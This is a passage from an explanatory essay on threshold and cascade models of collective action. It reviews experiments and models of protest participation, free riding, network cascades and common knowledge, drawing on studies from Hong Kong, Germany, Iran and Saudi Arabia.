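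Across the six urns with at least some visible balls, adding uncertainty by hiding half of the balls made people 4.2 percentage points more likely to adopt at some level of participation. It also raised the number of peers they needed by about one.

Each participant's threshold changed from urn to urn, but those who needed more peers than others for one urn tended to need more for the rest. The features of the urns and the participants' measured characteristics explained 34.9% of the variation in thresholds. Accounting for each participant's general tendency to need more or fewer peers raised this to 60.3%. Forecasters therefore have some hope of identifying who is likely to move early, though not precisely when.

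The measured characteristics were less helpful. People who were more optimistic about the hidden balls needed slightly fewer peers, as did men. The researchers also write that risk-averse people needed more, but their estimate of this effect is small and consistent with no effect. Risk aversion had a clearer effect on whether people would adopt at any level.

The 7.1% of answer sets that fitted no single threshold came from 73 of the 399 participants. The main statistical analysis included only the other 326, whose answers fitted a threshold for every urn.

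Another 101 participants made the same choices without any information about peers. For nearly every urn, they were more likely to adopt than participants considering what they would do if none of their peers adopted. So people who would act when told nothing about others may hesitate if they learn that no one else has acted. A survey that measures only whether people support something could therefore overestimate how many would go first.

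To estimate how the shifts could affect a whole population, Lazzaro and colleagues simulated adoption in 76 friendship networks from US schools, assigning the measured thresholds to students at random. With the attractive urn, adoption reached about 92% on average when no balls were hidden and 73% when half were. When all the balls were hidden, it reached about 5%. Each simulation used the same networks and thresholds from the same participants, so the difference came entirely from the product.

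These figures come from decisions about lotteries. Participants could not delay their decisions, faced no pressure to follow a social norm, and knew how many peers had adopted but not who they were. In real networks, people with low thresholds may cluster together, which the random assignment does not reflect. Most importantly for the question of stability, the researchers compared separate choices and did not follow people through a cascade. They leave it to future research to study thresholds that change as adoption spreads.

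### When randomness makes crowds more predictable

One would expect random variation in individual behaviour to make crowds harder to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, used simulations to show that a little of it can do the opposite. They replaced the rule that people always join at their threshold, and never before it, with a probability of taking part:

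p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold and L is current participation, both as percentages of the crowd. The number m sets how closely people stick to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, the value in most of the simulations, a person has a 50% chance of taking part when participation equals their threshold. The chance falls to about 12% when participation is 10 points below the threshold, and to about 2% when it is 20 points below. People can also drop out by chance, even after participation has passed their threshold.

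Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 crowds of 100 people from Granovetter's bell curve, with the spread set at its critical point. With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With the random element, the crowds converged on full participation within about 25 steps.

A cascade with fixed thresholds stops at the first gap, where too few people have joined to meet the lowest remaining threshold. Suppose six people are rioting and the lowest threshold among the rest is 8. With fixed thresholds, nobody else will ever join. With some randomness, the people whose thresholds are 8, 9 or 10 each have at least a 30% chance of joining at every step. If a few of them join at the same time, the riot gets past the gap. Many others are then ready to follow, because the average threshold is only 25.

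Randomness does not always lead everyone to join. Macy and Evtushenko spread thresholds evenly from 0 to 99 and left a gap at a random point. With fixed thresholds, the crowds stopped growing at sizes from very small to nearly complete. Adding randomness brought the final sizes closer to half the population, which made them somewhat easier to predict.

The effect also depends on group size. In groups of ten, outcomes varied almost as much with randomness as without it, because small groups have wider gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might cross them by chance. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation in about ten steps.

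If the average threshold is high enough, cascades with fixed thresholds reliably fail because there are too few instigators. In that case, randomness instead makes the outcome harder to predict, because someone occasionally acts without enough company and sets off a cascade. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation and suggest that it may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. In their simulations, random behaviour never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

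These results weaken the objection that forecasters need to know every threshold exactly. In Granovetter's pair of crowds, the outcome depends on whether one person's threshold is 1 or 2. In a large crowd whose members sometimes act on impulse, that difference may hardly matter, and a forecaster could do fairly well knowing only the general shape of the distribution of thresholds.

But these results come from simulations, which assume that each person's impulses are independent of everyone else's. A rumour that frightens a whole city pushes everyone's impulses in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. The simulated people can also join by mistake and step back without penalty, whereas a real protester who acts too early may be jailed and miss the next stage of the cascade.

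### Confusion in the Iranian Revolution

Even in those simulations, each person has a fixed threshold, and their behaviour varies around it. In *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, the sociologist Kurzman (2004) doubts that people living through a revolution have such stable thresholds. He bases his argument on interviews, memoirs and documents from the Iranian Revolution of 1979.

Kurzman distinguishes confusion from ordinary uncertainty, such as that of sports fans who know how the game works but not who will win. In Tehran in late 1978, people felt that the rules themselves had changed. They talked obsessively about politics, asked everyone they met what was going to happen, and tried to use the answers to work out what to do.

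Kurzman then considers whether a survey could have predicted the revolution. It would have asked whether people supported protest, how large a protest would have to be before they joined, and whether they expected it to get that large. In 1977, fear of the security forces would have kept most Iranians from answering. His deeper objection is that even honest answers would soon have been out of date, because the movement itself changed what people wanted, what they would do and what they expected. He denies that Iranians were merely revealing preferences they had hidden.

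One of his examples is Mehdi Bazargan, a liberal opponent of the Shah. In early September 1978, Bazargan still favoured a constitutional monarchy and doubted that religious scholars could govern. In October he visited the exiled Ayatollah Khomeini near Paris and urged him to accept the Shah's offer of elections. Khomeini refused, and Bazargan sided with him anyway. Another is a Tehran woman whose husband said that a year earlier her biggest problem had been the clothes she ordered from London. She had since become an Islamist activist.

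Kurzman argues that to explain an event is to claim that anyone who had known certain facts beforehand would have expected it. If the participants could not predict their own actions, earlier facts about them may not explain the revolution at all. His alternative, which he calls "anti-explanation", describes how people experienced the event without claiming that it was predictable.

Kurzman's evidence also casts doubt on Kuran's view that reduced repression helped to start the revolution. Kurzman finds a few signs that opposition figures saw a new opportunity in 1977, but none after the Shah cracked down that November. Iranians still feared repression during the mass protests of 1978. If the Shah's reforms had lowered their thresholds by making protest seem safer, one would expect more of them to have noticed the reduced risk.

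The best reply is that much of the confusion Kurzman describes was about what other people would do, and people can be unsure of that while having definite thresholds. A woman who will march if most of her street does can't say whether she will march tomorrow if she has no idea what her neighbors will do. Some of Kurzman's witnesses sound like her. A worker at a cement factory near Isfahan, for example, recalled speaking up once he was certain that the people were against the Shah.

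Kurzman himself argues that people in revolutions act largely on their best guesses about what others will do. He cites surveys of Dutch trade unionists, West German opponents of nuclear power and East Germans in 1989, all of which found that people who expected larger protests were more likely to take part. Keen protesters may have assumed that others were keen too, so the surveys don't prove that expectations changed behaviour. But they fit a threshold model at least as well as they fit the view that people had no stable way of responding to others.

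In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, a crowd can remain predictable even when individuals behave erratically, which also weakens the inference that a revolution is inexplicable because its participants were confused. People's own accounts may leave out important causes. Kurzman discusses the US civil rights sit-ins of the early 1960s, which participants described as spontaneous, "like a fever", although activists had done a good deal of organizing beforehand. He replies to this objection that people are more conscious of their choices when routines break down, but he accepts that a single revolution cannot test this.

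The reply works less well for people who really did change their minds about what they wanted. Granovetter allows for such changes and says that they do not invalidate his model. One could give the crowd a new threshold distribution, F_t, at each step:

r(t + 1) = F_t(r(t))

If the distribution of thresholds can change freely at every step, the equation can fit any sequence of crowd sizes, so fitting one doesn't explain it. The equation becomes testable only if researchers specify in advance what will move the thresholds and by how much, or measure the thresholds again as events unfold. Lazzaro and colleagues did something like this for lotteries, where they could control what changed. In a revolution, researchers would have to do it within weeks, with frightened people, while the crowd and the risks and benefits of joining it were changing.

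It is also unclear how many of Kurzman's examples are real conversions. Bazargan may still have preferred a constitutional monarchy but concluded that he could no longer get one. The woman in Tehran may have come to want an Islamic state because of the marches, or she may have hidden her sympathies until it was safe to show them. Her husband's description of her a year earlier doesn't show which, because he could describe only what she let him see.

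## Whether people join when others join

A cascade can grow only if people become more willing to act as they see or expect more people acting. Granovetter and Kuran both build this into their models. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists many later models of protest that do the same, and quotes a 2016 review article by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik which held that this pattern, known as strategic complementarity, "characterizes mass protests". The assumption sounds reasonable, because a crowd protects its members and a large protest seems more likely to succeed than a small one.

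An older argument, associated with Mancur Olson's 1965 work, predicts the opposite. If a march wins a concession from the government, everyone benefits, including those who stayed home, but only the marchers give up their afternoon and risk arrest. The more people are going anyway, the less difference one more makes, and the more tempting it is to stay home. Economists call this free riding, and it makes protest a case of strategic substitutes.

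Suppose a scandal makes an extra 10% of a town want to march, and everyone correctly anticipates the turnout. Let b be the number of percentage points by which a person's chance of marching changes when expected turnout rises by one point. Turnout then changes in total by

10 ÷ (1 − b)

If b is 0.5, people's decisions to join are complements, and the 10 extra points bring out another 5, which bring out another 2.5, and so on until turnout has risen by 20 points. If b is −0.5, the decisions are substitutes, and the same scandal raises turnout by less than 7 points because some people stay at home when they hear how many others are going.

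The size of b matters as well as its sign. In Granovetter's model, b is the slope of the curve F, and growth sustains itself only where that slope is about 1 or more. If b is 0.3, people are more likely to join when others do, but participation will not jump suddenly.

### Why researchers ask for guesses first

Comparing people who expect a big protest with people who expect a small one does not show how much expected turnout affects the decision to join, because people who are keen to go may assume that others are too. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving accurate information about how many others plan to go to some people, chosen at random. But the same information can raise the expectations of people who had guessed too low and lower those of people who had guessed too high.

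Suppose 20% of the staff at a hospital plan to attend a rally. Dana had guessed 5% and Lee had guessed 50%. If both are inclined to free ride, learning the true figure makes Dana less likely to go and Lee more likely. If both prefer a crowd, the effects are reversed. In either case the two changes may cancel out, so an experimenter who compared only the average attendance of informed and uninformed staff could wrongly conclude that nobody cared what the others did. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by recording everyone's guess before revealing the true figure, then analysing the people who guessed too low separately from those who guessed too high.

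### A march in Hong Kong

Supporters of democracy in Hong Kong used to march every 1 July against the rule of the Chinese Communist Party. A week before the 2016 march, Cantoni and colleagues asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go. The students also guessed what percentage of the other students surveyed planned to go and what percentage actually would. They could earn HK$10 for each guess within two percentage points of the truth.

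About 17% of the students said they would go or probably would. The average guess was close, at 15.8%, but individual guesses varied widely. On the day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure and asked everyone to guess again how many would actually attend. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone.

The information changed expectations as intended. Among students who had guessed too low, it raised the share of fellow participants they expected to march by about 4.5 percentage points. Among those who had guessed too high, it lowered that share by about 9.5 points. Attendance moved the other way in both groups. The numbers of marchers below follow from the published percentages:

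| Students' original guess | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |
| All students | 11 of 401 (2.7%) | 26 of 833 (3.1%) |

The average in the bottom row is misleading on its own. Without the students' earlier guesses, the experiment would have appeared to show that information about others made almost no difference.

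The table also shows that only 37 of the 1,234 students marched. The fall among those who had guessed too low is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The larger effect, among those who had guessed too high, depends on a comparison group with a single marcher. Three more marchers in that group would have cut the difference from 6.4 points to 3.7. Cantoni and colleagues randomly reassigned the students to the two conditions 10,000 times to check how often chance alone would produce such differences, and found similar levels of significance. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

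It is also unclear which expectation mattered. Students who had guessed too high lowered their estimates of how many classmates would march, but the information had no clear effect on their estimates of the total crowd. They may have been responding to what they expected their classmates to do rather than to the expected size of the march.

Some more obvious objections are weaker. Students who had guessed too low became less likely to march after hearing that 17% planned to. If the figure had changed their opinion of the movement, or made them think that the researchers wanted them to go, they should have become more likely to march. Students might also have lied about attending, but the march was peaceful, and a list experiment suggested that they were willing to admit to views as sensitive as support for Hong Kong's independence. They did hide support for political violence. About 22% expressed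 it when asked directly, and the list experiment implied a true share about 17 points higher.

Cantoni and colleagues offer several explanations for the free riding. Students who cared more about others' welfare were more likely to protest, even after accounting for ideology, which makes sense if they saw protesting as a contribution to a common good. Students also thought that a bigger march was more likely to succeed but more likely to provoke a crackdown, whereas threshold models usually assume that protesters are safer in larger crowds. Joining a small march may also prove one's commitment better than joining a large one. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought had friends with more extreme politics than other marchers did.

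In *Protests as Strategic Games*, an earlier draft of the article, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2017) combined the changes in expectations and attendance into a single estimate. Each extra point of expected participation reduced a student's chance of marching by about half a point, so b was roughly −0.5. They warn against taking this estimate too literally, because the information may have changed more than one expectation at once.

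### Climate strikes in four German cities

*Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) used a similar design with older participants and a different cause. On 20 September 2019, the youth movement Fridays for Future held climate protests around the world and, for the first time, explicitly invited adults. The researchers surveyed adults aged 18 to 69 in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, and 1,510 completed all three surveys.

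In the first survey, about a third of respondents in each city said they would attend or probably would. In the second, in the days before the protest, the researchers told a random two-thirds of respondents the figure for their own city. This raised expected attendance by about 4 percentage points among people who had guessed too low and lowered it by 5 to 6 points among those who had guessed too high. In the third survey, about 11 weeks after the protest, about 11% said they had taken part in their city's protest.

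Jarke-Neuert and colleagues used the random assignment to isolate the effect of expectations. They estimate that each extra percentage point of expected participation lowered the average person's chance of attending by 0.67 points. This result is firmer than the Hong Kong one because about 166 people attended, compared with 37 there. It is still imprecise, since the reported margin of error allows for a fall of between about 0.3 and 1.1 points.

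The information had a modest effect. If each additional point of expected participation reduces attendance by 0.67 points, a 4-point rise would reduce it by nearly 3 points. The study's statistical model also predicts that 59% of people would attend if their expectations of participation fell by 40 points. The information changed expectations by far less than that, so the prediction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the relationship between expectations and attendance.

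In the experiment, raising people's expectations of turnout made them less likely to attend. Yet people who expected more participation were slightly more likely to attend, probably because those who cared about the climate were both more likely to go and more optimistic about others. Without the experiment, this correlation would have suggested the wrong direction of effect. The surveys Kurzman cites found the same correlation, so the effect there could also have been negative.

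People also predicted turnout badly. Just before the climate protest, respondents expected about 26% of their fellow respondents to attend, more than twice the share who did. In Hong Kong, 17% of students planned to march and 3% of those in the experiment went. Models that assume everyone correctly predicts the size of the crowd, as in the calculation with b above, are therefore simplifications even for protests announced in advance. The gap between plans and attendance also suggests that studies measuring only intentions may be a poor guide to who will turn out.

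### Opposite reactions at the same protests

Another German experiment suggests that protesters don't always free ride, so forecasters can't assume that people will be less likely to join when they expect others to. In Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) held protests, and left-wing groups organized counter-protests on the same day. Researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 potential participants from both sides.

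Each person saw one turnout forecast for their own side's protest and one for the opposing side's. The researchers had gathered high and low forecasts from people familiar with the events, and randomly chose which ones each person saw. The low and high forecasts were 5,000 and 10,000 people in Berlin, and 1,000 and 3,000 in Erfurt.

A high turnout forecast for their own side made right-wing respondents less willing to attend, by 0.15 standard deviations, and left-wing respondents more willing, by 0.17. Each effect amounts to a change of about 6 percentage points in the likelihood of saying they would go. Forecasts of the opposing side's turnout had no clear effect on either group.

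An average can also conceal a response when groups react differently to the same kind of news. In Hong Kong, students apparently shared a tendency to free ride, but the news they received moved their expectations in different directions. In Berlin and Erfurt, people on the left and right reacted differently to the same kind of forecast. An analysis that combined the two groups could have found almost no effect. Recording people's earlier guesses would not have solved this problem, because the researchers also had to know which groups to compare.

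The evidence is weaker for attendance than for intentions. The researchers asked participants to send a photograph of themselves at the protest, but only a few in Berlin and nobody in Erfurt did. Left-wing respondents in Berlin were more likely to send one if they had seen a high forecast. Right-wing respondents seemed less likely to, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

One possible explanation is that the left-wing events were more enjoyable, and a larger crowd may have added to the enjoyment. Berlin's club scene joined the counter-protest with electronic music, and Erfurt's had a free pop concert, while the AfD offered speeches. Left-wing respondents also knew more people who had protested before and could expect more public approval. In a separate national survey, 43% of people said they would praise the Berlin counter-protesters, while only 20% would praise the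 AfD's protesters. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers had not planned in advance to test them, and the two sides differed in too many ways to tell which one mattered.

Protest experience may also affect how people respond to expected turnout. Among AfD supporters, a forecast of high turnout reduced willingness to attend by 0.4 standard deviations in those who had not protested before, and by only 0.08 in those who had. If this pattern is common, cascades would be harder to start, because a growing movement has to recruit people who have never protested.

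### When friends go

Studies of social networks provide the best evidence that participation can spread. González (2020) studied the 2011 protests by Chilean high-school students for education reform. According to Jarke-Neuert and colleagues, the study used daily attendance records to identify who skipped school on days of national protest, and found that students were more likely to skip when others in their network did.

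Friends often behave alike because they have similar views, so González used the partial overlap between students' networks to help separate influence from similarity. Suppose Ana is friends with Beto, and Beto is friends with Carla, but Ana and Carla have no connection. Something that directly affects only Carla can reach Ana only through Beto. If it leads Beto to skip school and Ana follows, similar views are a less likely explanation for Ana's choice.

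School records avoid the problem of false or faulty memories, but they only show which students were absent, and some of those students may not have marched. Friends may also have skipped school together because a day off is more fun with company, whatever they thought of the cause.

Cantoni and colleagues raise a broader objection in their 2019 article. A friend who joins a protest shows you that one more person is going, but may also tell you where it starts or persuade you that the cause is just. González's method measures these effects together, as does Manacorda and Tesei's study of Africa, which found that mobile phones increased mass protest during economic downturns. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues report that this finding fits a model in which people are more likely to protest when their neighbours do, but phones also spread news and practical details.

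*Protests* (Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, therefore distinguishes social from strategic complementarity. Friends may protest together because they share information or can organize more easily, even if expecting a larger crowd would make each of them less likely to go.

This distinction matters more for Kuran's model than for Granovetter's. Granovetter's cascade requires only that one person's action make another's more likely, for whatever reason. If Ana joins because Beto told her the meeting point, participation has still spread. Kuran's cascade requires people to be more likely to join when they expect more others to join, and the experiments in Hong Kong and the four German cities found the opposite. Those experiments therefore count more against Kuran's assumption than against Granovetter's, at least for protests of that kind.

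Both kinds of evidence can also be right about the same person. Mei may refuse to march without her two closest friends, yet decide she isn't needed when she hears that 200,000 strangers are going. Cantoni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their 2017 draft, because they did not measure what students expected their close friends to do.

A later experiment in Hong Kong supports it. Bursztyn and the four researchers who had studied the 2016 march randomly varied incentives to take part across students' social networks. The 2024 review reports that taking part in the 2017 march made a student about 47% more likely to join the next year's march, and that new or stronger ties between participants played a key role. Students at the same university may therefore have free ridden on the crowd while being drawn in by their friends.

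A movement that spreads between friends may behave differently from one that spreads through reports of its size. News that a protest will be huge could discourage people who would have come if a friend had asked them. An extra marcher's total effect on turnout would then depend on how many people hear about that marcher from a friend and how many hear only that the crowd has grown. None of these studies measured both effects for the same protest.

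### How far the results reach

The experiments show that we can't simply assume people are more likely to join when others do, but they don't show that cascades never happen. Each experiment estimates a group's average response, and a group that free rides on average may still contain people who join only when others do. Measuring individual responses would require something like the strategy method. Lazzaro and colleagues used it for lotteries, but a person who adopts a risky product keeps the winnings, so there was no shared benefit to free ride on.

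The protests were also fairly safe. Hong Kong still protected freedom of assembly in 2016, and the German events were lawful and publicly announced. When the police may shoot, the protection a crowd offers could matter far more than the temptation to stay at home. Cantoni and colleagues expect substitutes to be most common in long-running movements that demand rights from partly democratic governments. They think complements may dominate in one-off protests that will end in either a dictator's fall or the movement's destruction.

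The movement's aims may have a similar effect. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Shadmehr (2021) in which people free ride when a movement's goal is modest, but want others to join them when the goal is to overthrow the system. A few thousand people may be enough to save a local library, so any one supporter can leave it to the rest. An uprising that falls short may achieve nothing and send its participants to prison, so each person has more reason to wait for others. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the left and right in Berlin reacted in opposite ways even though they faced the same police on the same day and neither was trying to overthrow the state.

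The results are also local in another sense, because they concern small changes around the levels of participation that people already expected. Imagine a town where the share of people who turn out depends on the share they expect:

| Expected turnout | Actual turnout |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |

At first, turnout is steady at 10%. An experiment that raised expected turnout to 20% would correctly find that people free ride. But if something convinced the town that half its people would march, 65% would come. Expectations would then rise further, and turnout would settle at 80%. The tipping point is an expected turnout of 40%, far above the 20% tested in the experiment.

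The town could still have a cascade, but only if a large shock pushed expected turnout from 10% to above 40%. Starting from 10%, each small rise in expected turnout would reduce attendance, so a forecaster would be wrong to expect each new marcher to bring another.

No one knows whether real movements have such a curve. The 2017 draft suggests that committed activists may keep a small movement alive despite free riding until it is large enough for its size to attract people, and it notes that months of small protests in East Germany preceded the mass demonstrations of late 1989. That sequence could reflect a change from substitutes to complements, but it could also have occurred simply because protesting became less dangerous. In their 2024 review, Cantoni and colleagues still list as an open question whether such a change triggers large protests.

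Supporters of a threshold model can explain away almost any evidence by saying that the sign of the effect changes, until someone tests that claim. If a protest stays small, they can say that people were still free riding, and if it grows suddenly, they can say that other people's turnout had begun to encourage people to join. To make the claim testable, they would have to name the conditions or the level of turnout at which the sign should change. Researchers could then repeat the Hong Kong design on both sides of that point, while the movement was growing and before anyone knew how large it would become.

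## What people can see of one another

People can respond only to participation they know about. In the simplest threshold model, everyone knows exactly how many people have acted, because r in the rule r(t + 1) = F(r(t)) is the true share of the whole population that has acted. That may be nearly right for a crowd in a square, but most people in a city see only a few streets, and a boycott takes place largely at home, where others can't see it.

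Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If everyone can see everyone else, all ten join, one after another. If each person can see only four others, those with thresholds of 5 or more never see enough people acting to join, so at most five people take part.

Even five participants are unlikely, because the person with threshold 4 would have to see exactly the four people with lower thresholds, the person with threshold 3 would have to see all three below that, and so on. If chance decides whom each person sees, all five join only about once in 36,000 tries. More than half the time, the person with threshold 1 can't see the instigator, so nobody follows and there is only one participant, although a forecaster who knew every threshold would have predicted ten.

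### When one friend is a large share

The thresholds in that example are numbers of people. If a threshold is instead a share of the people someone can see, a cascade can spread more easily when each person sees fewer others. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) assumed that a person acts once a certain share of their neighbours have, where neighbours are the people whose behaviour they take into account. He chose shares because one neighbour's action matters less to someone with many neighbours.

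If everyone needs 30% of their friends to be active before they join, one active friend is enough for a person with three friends, since one in three is 33%. A person with ten friends needs three active ones, and hardly anyone has that many when a movement is just starting.

Watts calls people vulnerable if a single active neighbour is enough to bring them in. For a person with k neighbours, that means a threshold of 1/k or less. In a large random network where each person has few neighbours, the first participants almost never have a neighbour in common, so a small movement can grow only through vulnerable people. A very large cascade therefore needs enough vulnerable people with links to one another. Watts's condition is

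Σ k(k − 1) × v(k) × p(k) > z

Here p(k) is the share of people who have k neighbours, v(k) is the chance that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Dividing the left side by z gives the average number of new links created each time the movement tries to spread along one link. A vulnerable person at the other end joins and exposes their k − 1 other neighbours, while someone who isn't vulnerable doesn't join yet and so adds no new links. The movement can keep spreading if the average is above 1.

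If everyone has a threshold of 18%, a person with five or fewer neighbours will act once one of them does. When links form at random and people have four neighbours on average, each link that spreads the behaviour leads to about 1.7 more, so a single person can sometimes set off a huge cascade. With ten neighbours on average, the figure falls to about 0.1 and the behaviour soon stops spreading. The thresholds are the same, but each person now sees more people who haven't acted. Too few links also prevent huge cascades, because a network with fewer than about one neighbour per person on average splits into small, separate groups.

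Cascades are rare but enormous when people have almost too many neighbours for cascades to spread. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 people with about six neighbours each, each trial starting with one randomly chosen person. Only one trial produced a large cascade, and it reached essentially the whole network. After the vulnerable people had joined, others began to see several active neighbours and joined too. Nothing about the person who started it stood out beforehand. Anyone who had watched several hundred trials fail would reasonably have concluded that the network was stable.

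In Watts's random networks, a person's friends rarely know each other, so the exact figures may not apply to real communities. But Siegel modelled several types of network in *Social Networks and Collective Action* and also concluded that extra ties don't always help.

Whether people respond to the number or the share of their friends who take part probably depends on why their friends' behavior matters to them. The share of friends who smoked explained smoking at the US high school better than the number did. But a protester afraid of arrest has more reason to respond to the number, because three companions give the same protection to someone with three friends as to someone with thirty.

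### Getting from friends back to the population

If people respond to their friends, a forecaster can still use Granovetter's rule for a whole population, but has to work out F from the local rule. Wiedermann and colleagues derive a formula for this. Suppose everyone who might act will do so once more than half of their friends have. When 30% of the population is active, on average only 30% of a person's friends are active, but by chance some people have a much higher share than others. F(30%) is the probability that more than half of a person's friends are active.

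For people with ten friends on average, the formula gives these values:

| Share of the population already active | Share of people who see a majority of their friends active |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 87% |

Population-wide thresholds therefore range from below 30% to above 70%. The forecaster can draw the curve knowing only the average number of friends and the share of them who must act first.

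The calculation assumes that active people are scattered at random through the network, but people recruit their friends, so active people cluster. Wiedermann and colleagues report that their formula works well when participation has nearly settled, but less well during a cascade if the required share is near the middle of the range, as in the example. Forecasters most need the curve while participation is changing. The researchers derived the formula only for random networks and left tests against historical cases to future work.

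### Knowing what others know

A person may know exactly how many people have acted and still lack information that would change their decision. Suppose a tenant would join a rent strike if most of the 30 households in her building did. She may not know that 12 households have already stopped paying. She may know this but not know that 25 households would like to strike. Or she may have learned this from the result of a secret ballot, but not know whether anyone else has seen it.

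This last kind of ignorance could keep the employees with private letters silent. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) shows how much people may need to know about each other with the example of two co-workers separated by the crowd on a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink, and each wants to go only if the other does. Even if one of them hears the shout and sees her colleague look up, she may still stay on the bus, because he may not know that she heard and so would have no reason to get off.

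The pattern of friendships can determine whether people have this knowledge. In another of Chwe's examples, four people will each join a protest if at least two others do, and each knows only their own friends' wishes. Ines is friends with Tom and Sue, who are both friends with Ravi, so the friendships form a square. Ines knows that Tom and Sue, the two companions she needs, are willing, but she knows nothing about Ravi. If he were unwilling, Tom would have only Ines to rely on and would stay at home. Ines therefore can't count on Tom or, for the same reason, on Sue. The others are in the same position, so nobody goes, although all four want to.

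If Ines were friends with Ravi instead of Sue, there would still be four friendships, but Ines, Tom and Ravi would all know one another. Each would know that all three were willing, and that the other two knew it too. Those three would go, and Sue, whose only friend would be Ravi, would stay at home.

Chwe uses this to explain why close friends seem to matter so much in protest movements, even though news travels faster through acquaintances. He compares two networks of 30 people in which everyone hears from three others. After four steps, a person has heard from almost everyone in the network of acquaintances, but from only about a third of the group in the network of close friends, who tend to know the same people. Yet in a study of volunteers for Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi, the sociologist Doug McAdam found that people with a close tie to another potential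 participant were more likely to take part, while weaker ties made no difference. Chwe suggests this is because close friends are more likely to know what their other friends know.

The Freedom Summer data fit that explanation but don't establish it. Close friends also resemble and persuade one another. The association also disappeared when McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen took membership in organizations into account. Chwe replies that belonging to a church or civil rights group may create the same shared knowledge. He proposes asking protesters whether the friends who took part with them also knew each other, which would be a more direct test.

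The argument also depends on how cautious people are. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1999) assumes that people act only if they are certain that enough others will. But Ines might take a chance if she thought Ravi was probably willing. The four could also talk for one more round in the square, after which everyone would have heard about everyone else, and in Chwe's model all four would then go.

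Two-way communication can allow a cascade that would stop in Granovetter's model. In his second crowd, the instigator riots alone because nobody has a threshold of 1. But suppose the two people with threshold 2 are friends and know each other's thresholds. They can join at the same time, because each will then have two companions, the other friend and the instigator. The person with threshold 3 then joins, and the remaining 96 follow. From simulations with 30 people, Chwe concluded that the simple model overstates the fragility of collective action. Small changes in the lowest thresholds have such a large effect in that model because early participants never learn anything about the people who might join next.

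*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) divides participants into stages, from the first adopters to the last. People at each stage need to know about people in earlier stages, as in Granovetter's model, but they also need common knowledge among themselves.

### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

There is strong experimental evidence that misjudging what others privately think can affect behaviour. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. In October 2017 they brought 500 men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area and on average knew about half of the others.

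The men reported anonymously on their phones whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in their session agreed. The closest guess won a gift card. Across the sessions 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and nearly three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened since and got usable answers from 381.

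| Outcome | Not told the figure | Told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife later applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife later had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home at follow-up | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The rise in employment could easily be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant, but the interview figures represent 11 wives in one group and two in the other, and husbands reported all the later outcomes. Men who had seen the figure also still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support for women working, at 57% compared with 44% among the rest.

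The rise in sign-ups came from men who had not overestimated support. Their rate rose from 21% to 34%, while the rate among men who had overestimated it fell slightly, from 31% to 28%. One would expect this pattern if beliefs about others caused the change, but the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant.

Bursztyn and colleagues used a national survey of about 1,500 married men to check whether men exaggerated their support to please the researchers. When asked directly, 82% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and a list experiment put the figure at 80%. The researchers did not ask men in the main experiment for their own opinion a second time, so some may have changed it after seeing how many other men agreed.

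The researchers also tested the information on women who were looking for work. A Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work conducting interviews, either by telephone from home or in shopping malls for 20% more pay plus transport. It told a random half of them that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. Of the women who were told this, 33% chose the malls and 27% turned up, compared with 18% and 15% of the others. The company recorded who came, so this result doesn't rely on self-reports.

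In the Riyadh sessions, each man saw the true figure on his own phone, and half the men in the room never saw it. The information still changed behaviour, so common knowledge can't have been essential. A husband who fears disapproval mainly needs to know what his neighbours think and, unlike the co-workers on the bus, doesn't need others to act when he does. The study did not show a cascade, because Bursztyn and colleagues had no data on whether one woman's job led other families to follow.

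### Why people guess too low, and when correcting them helps

A later survey of male and female students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the underestimation. But the students' answers followed markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects their families. Agreement that women should be allowed to work may therefore hide disagreement about working mothers, and a husband who learns only the general figure could overestimate how much approval his own family would receive.

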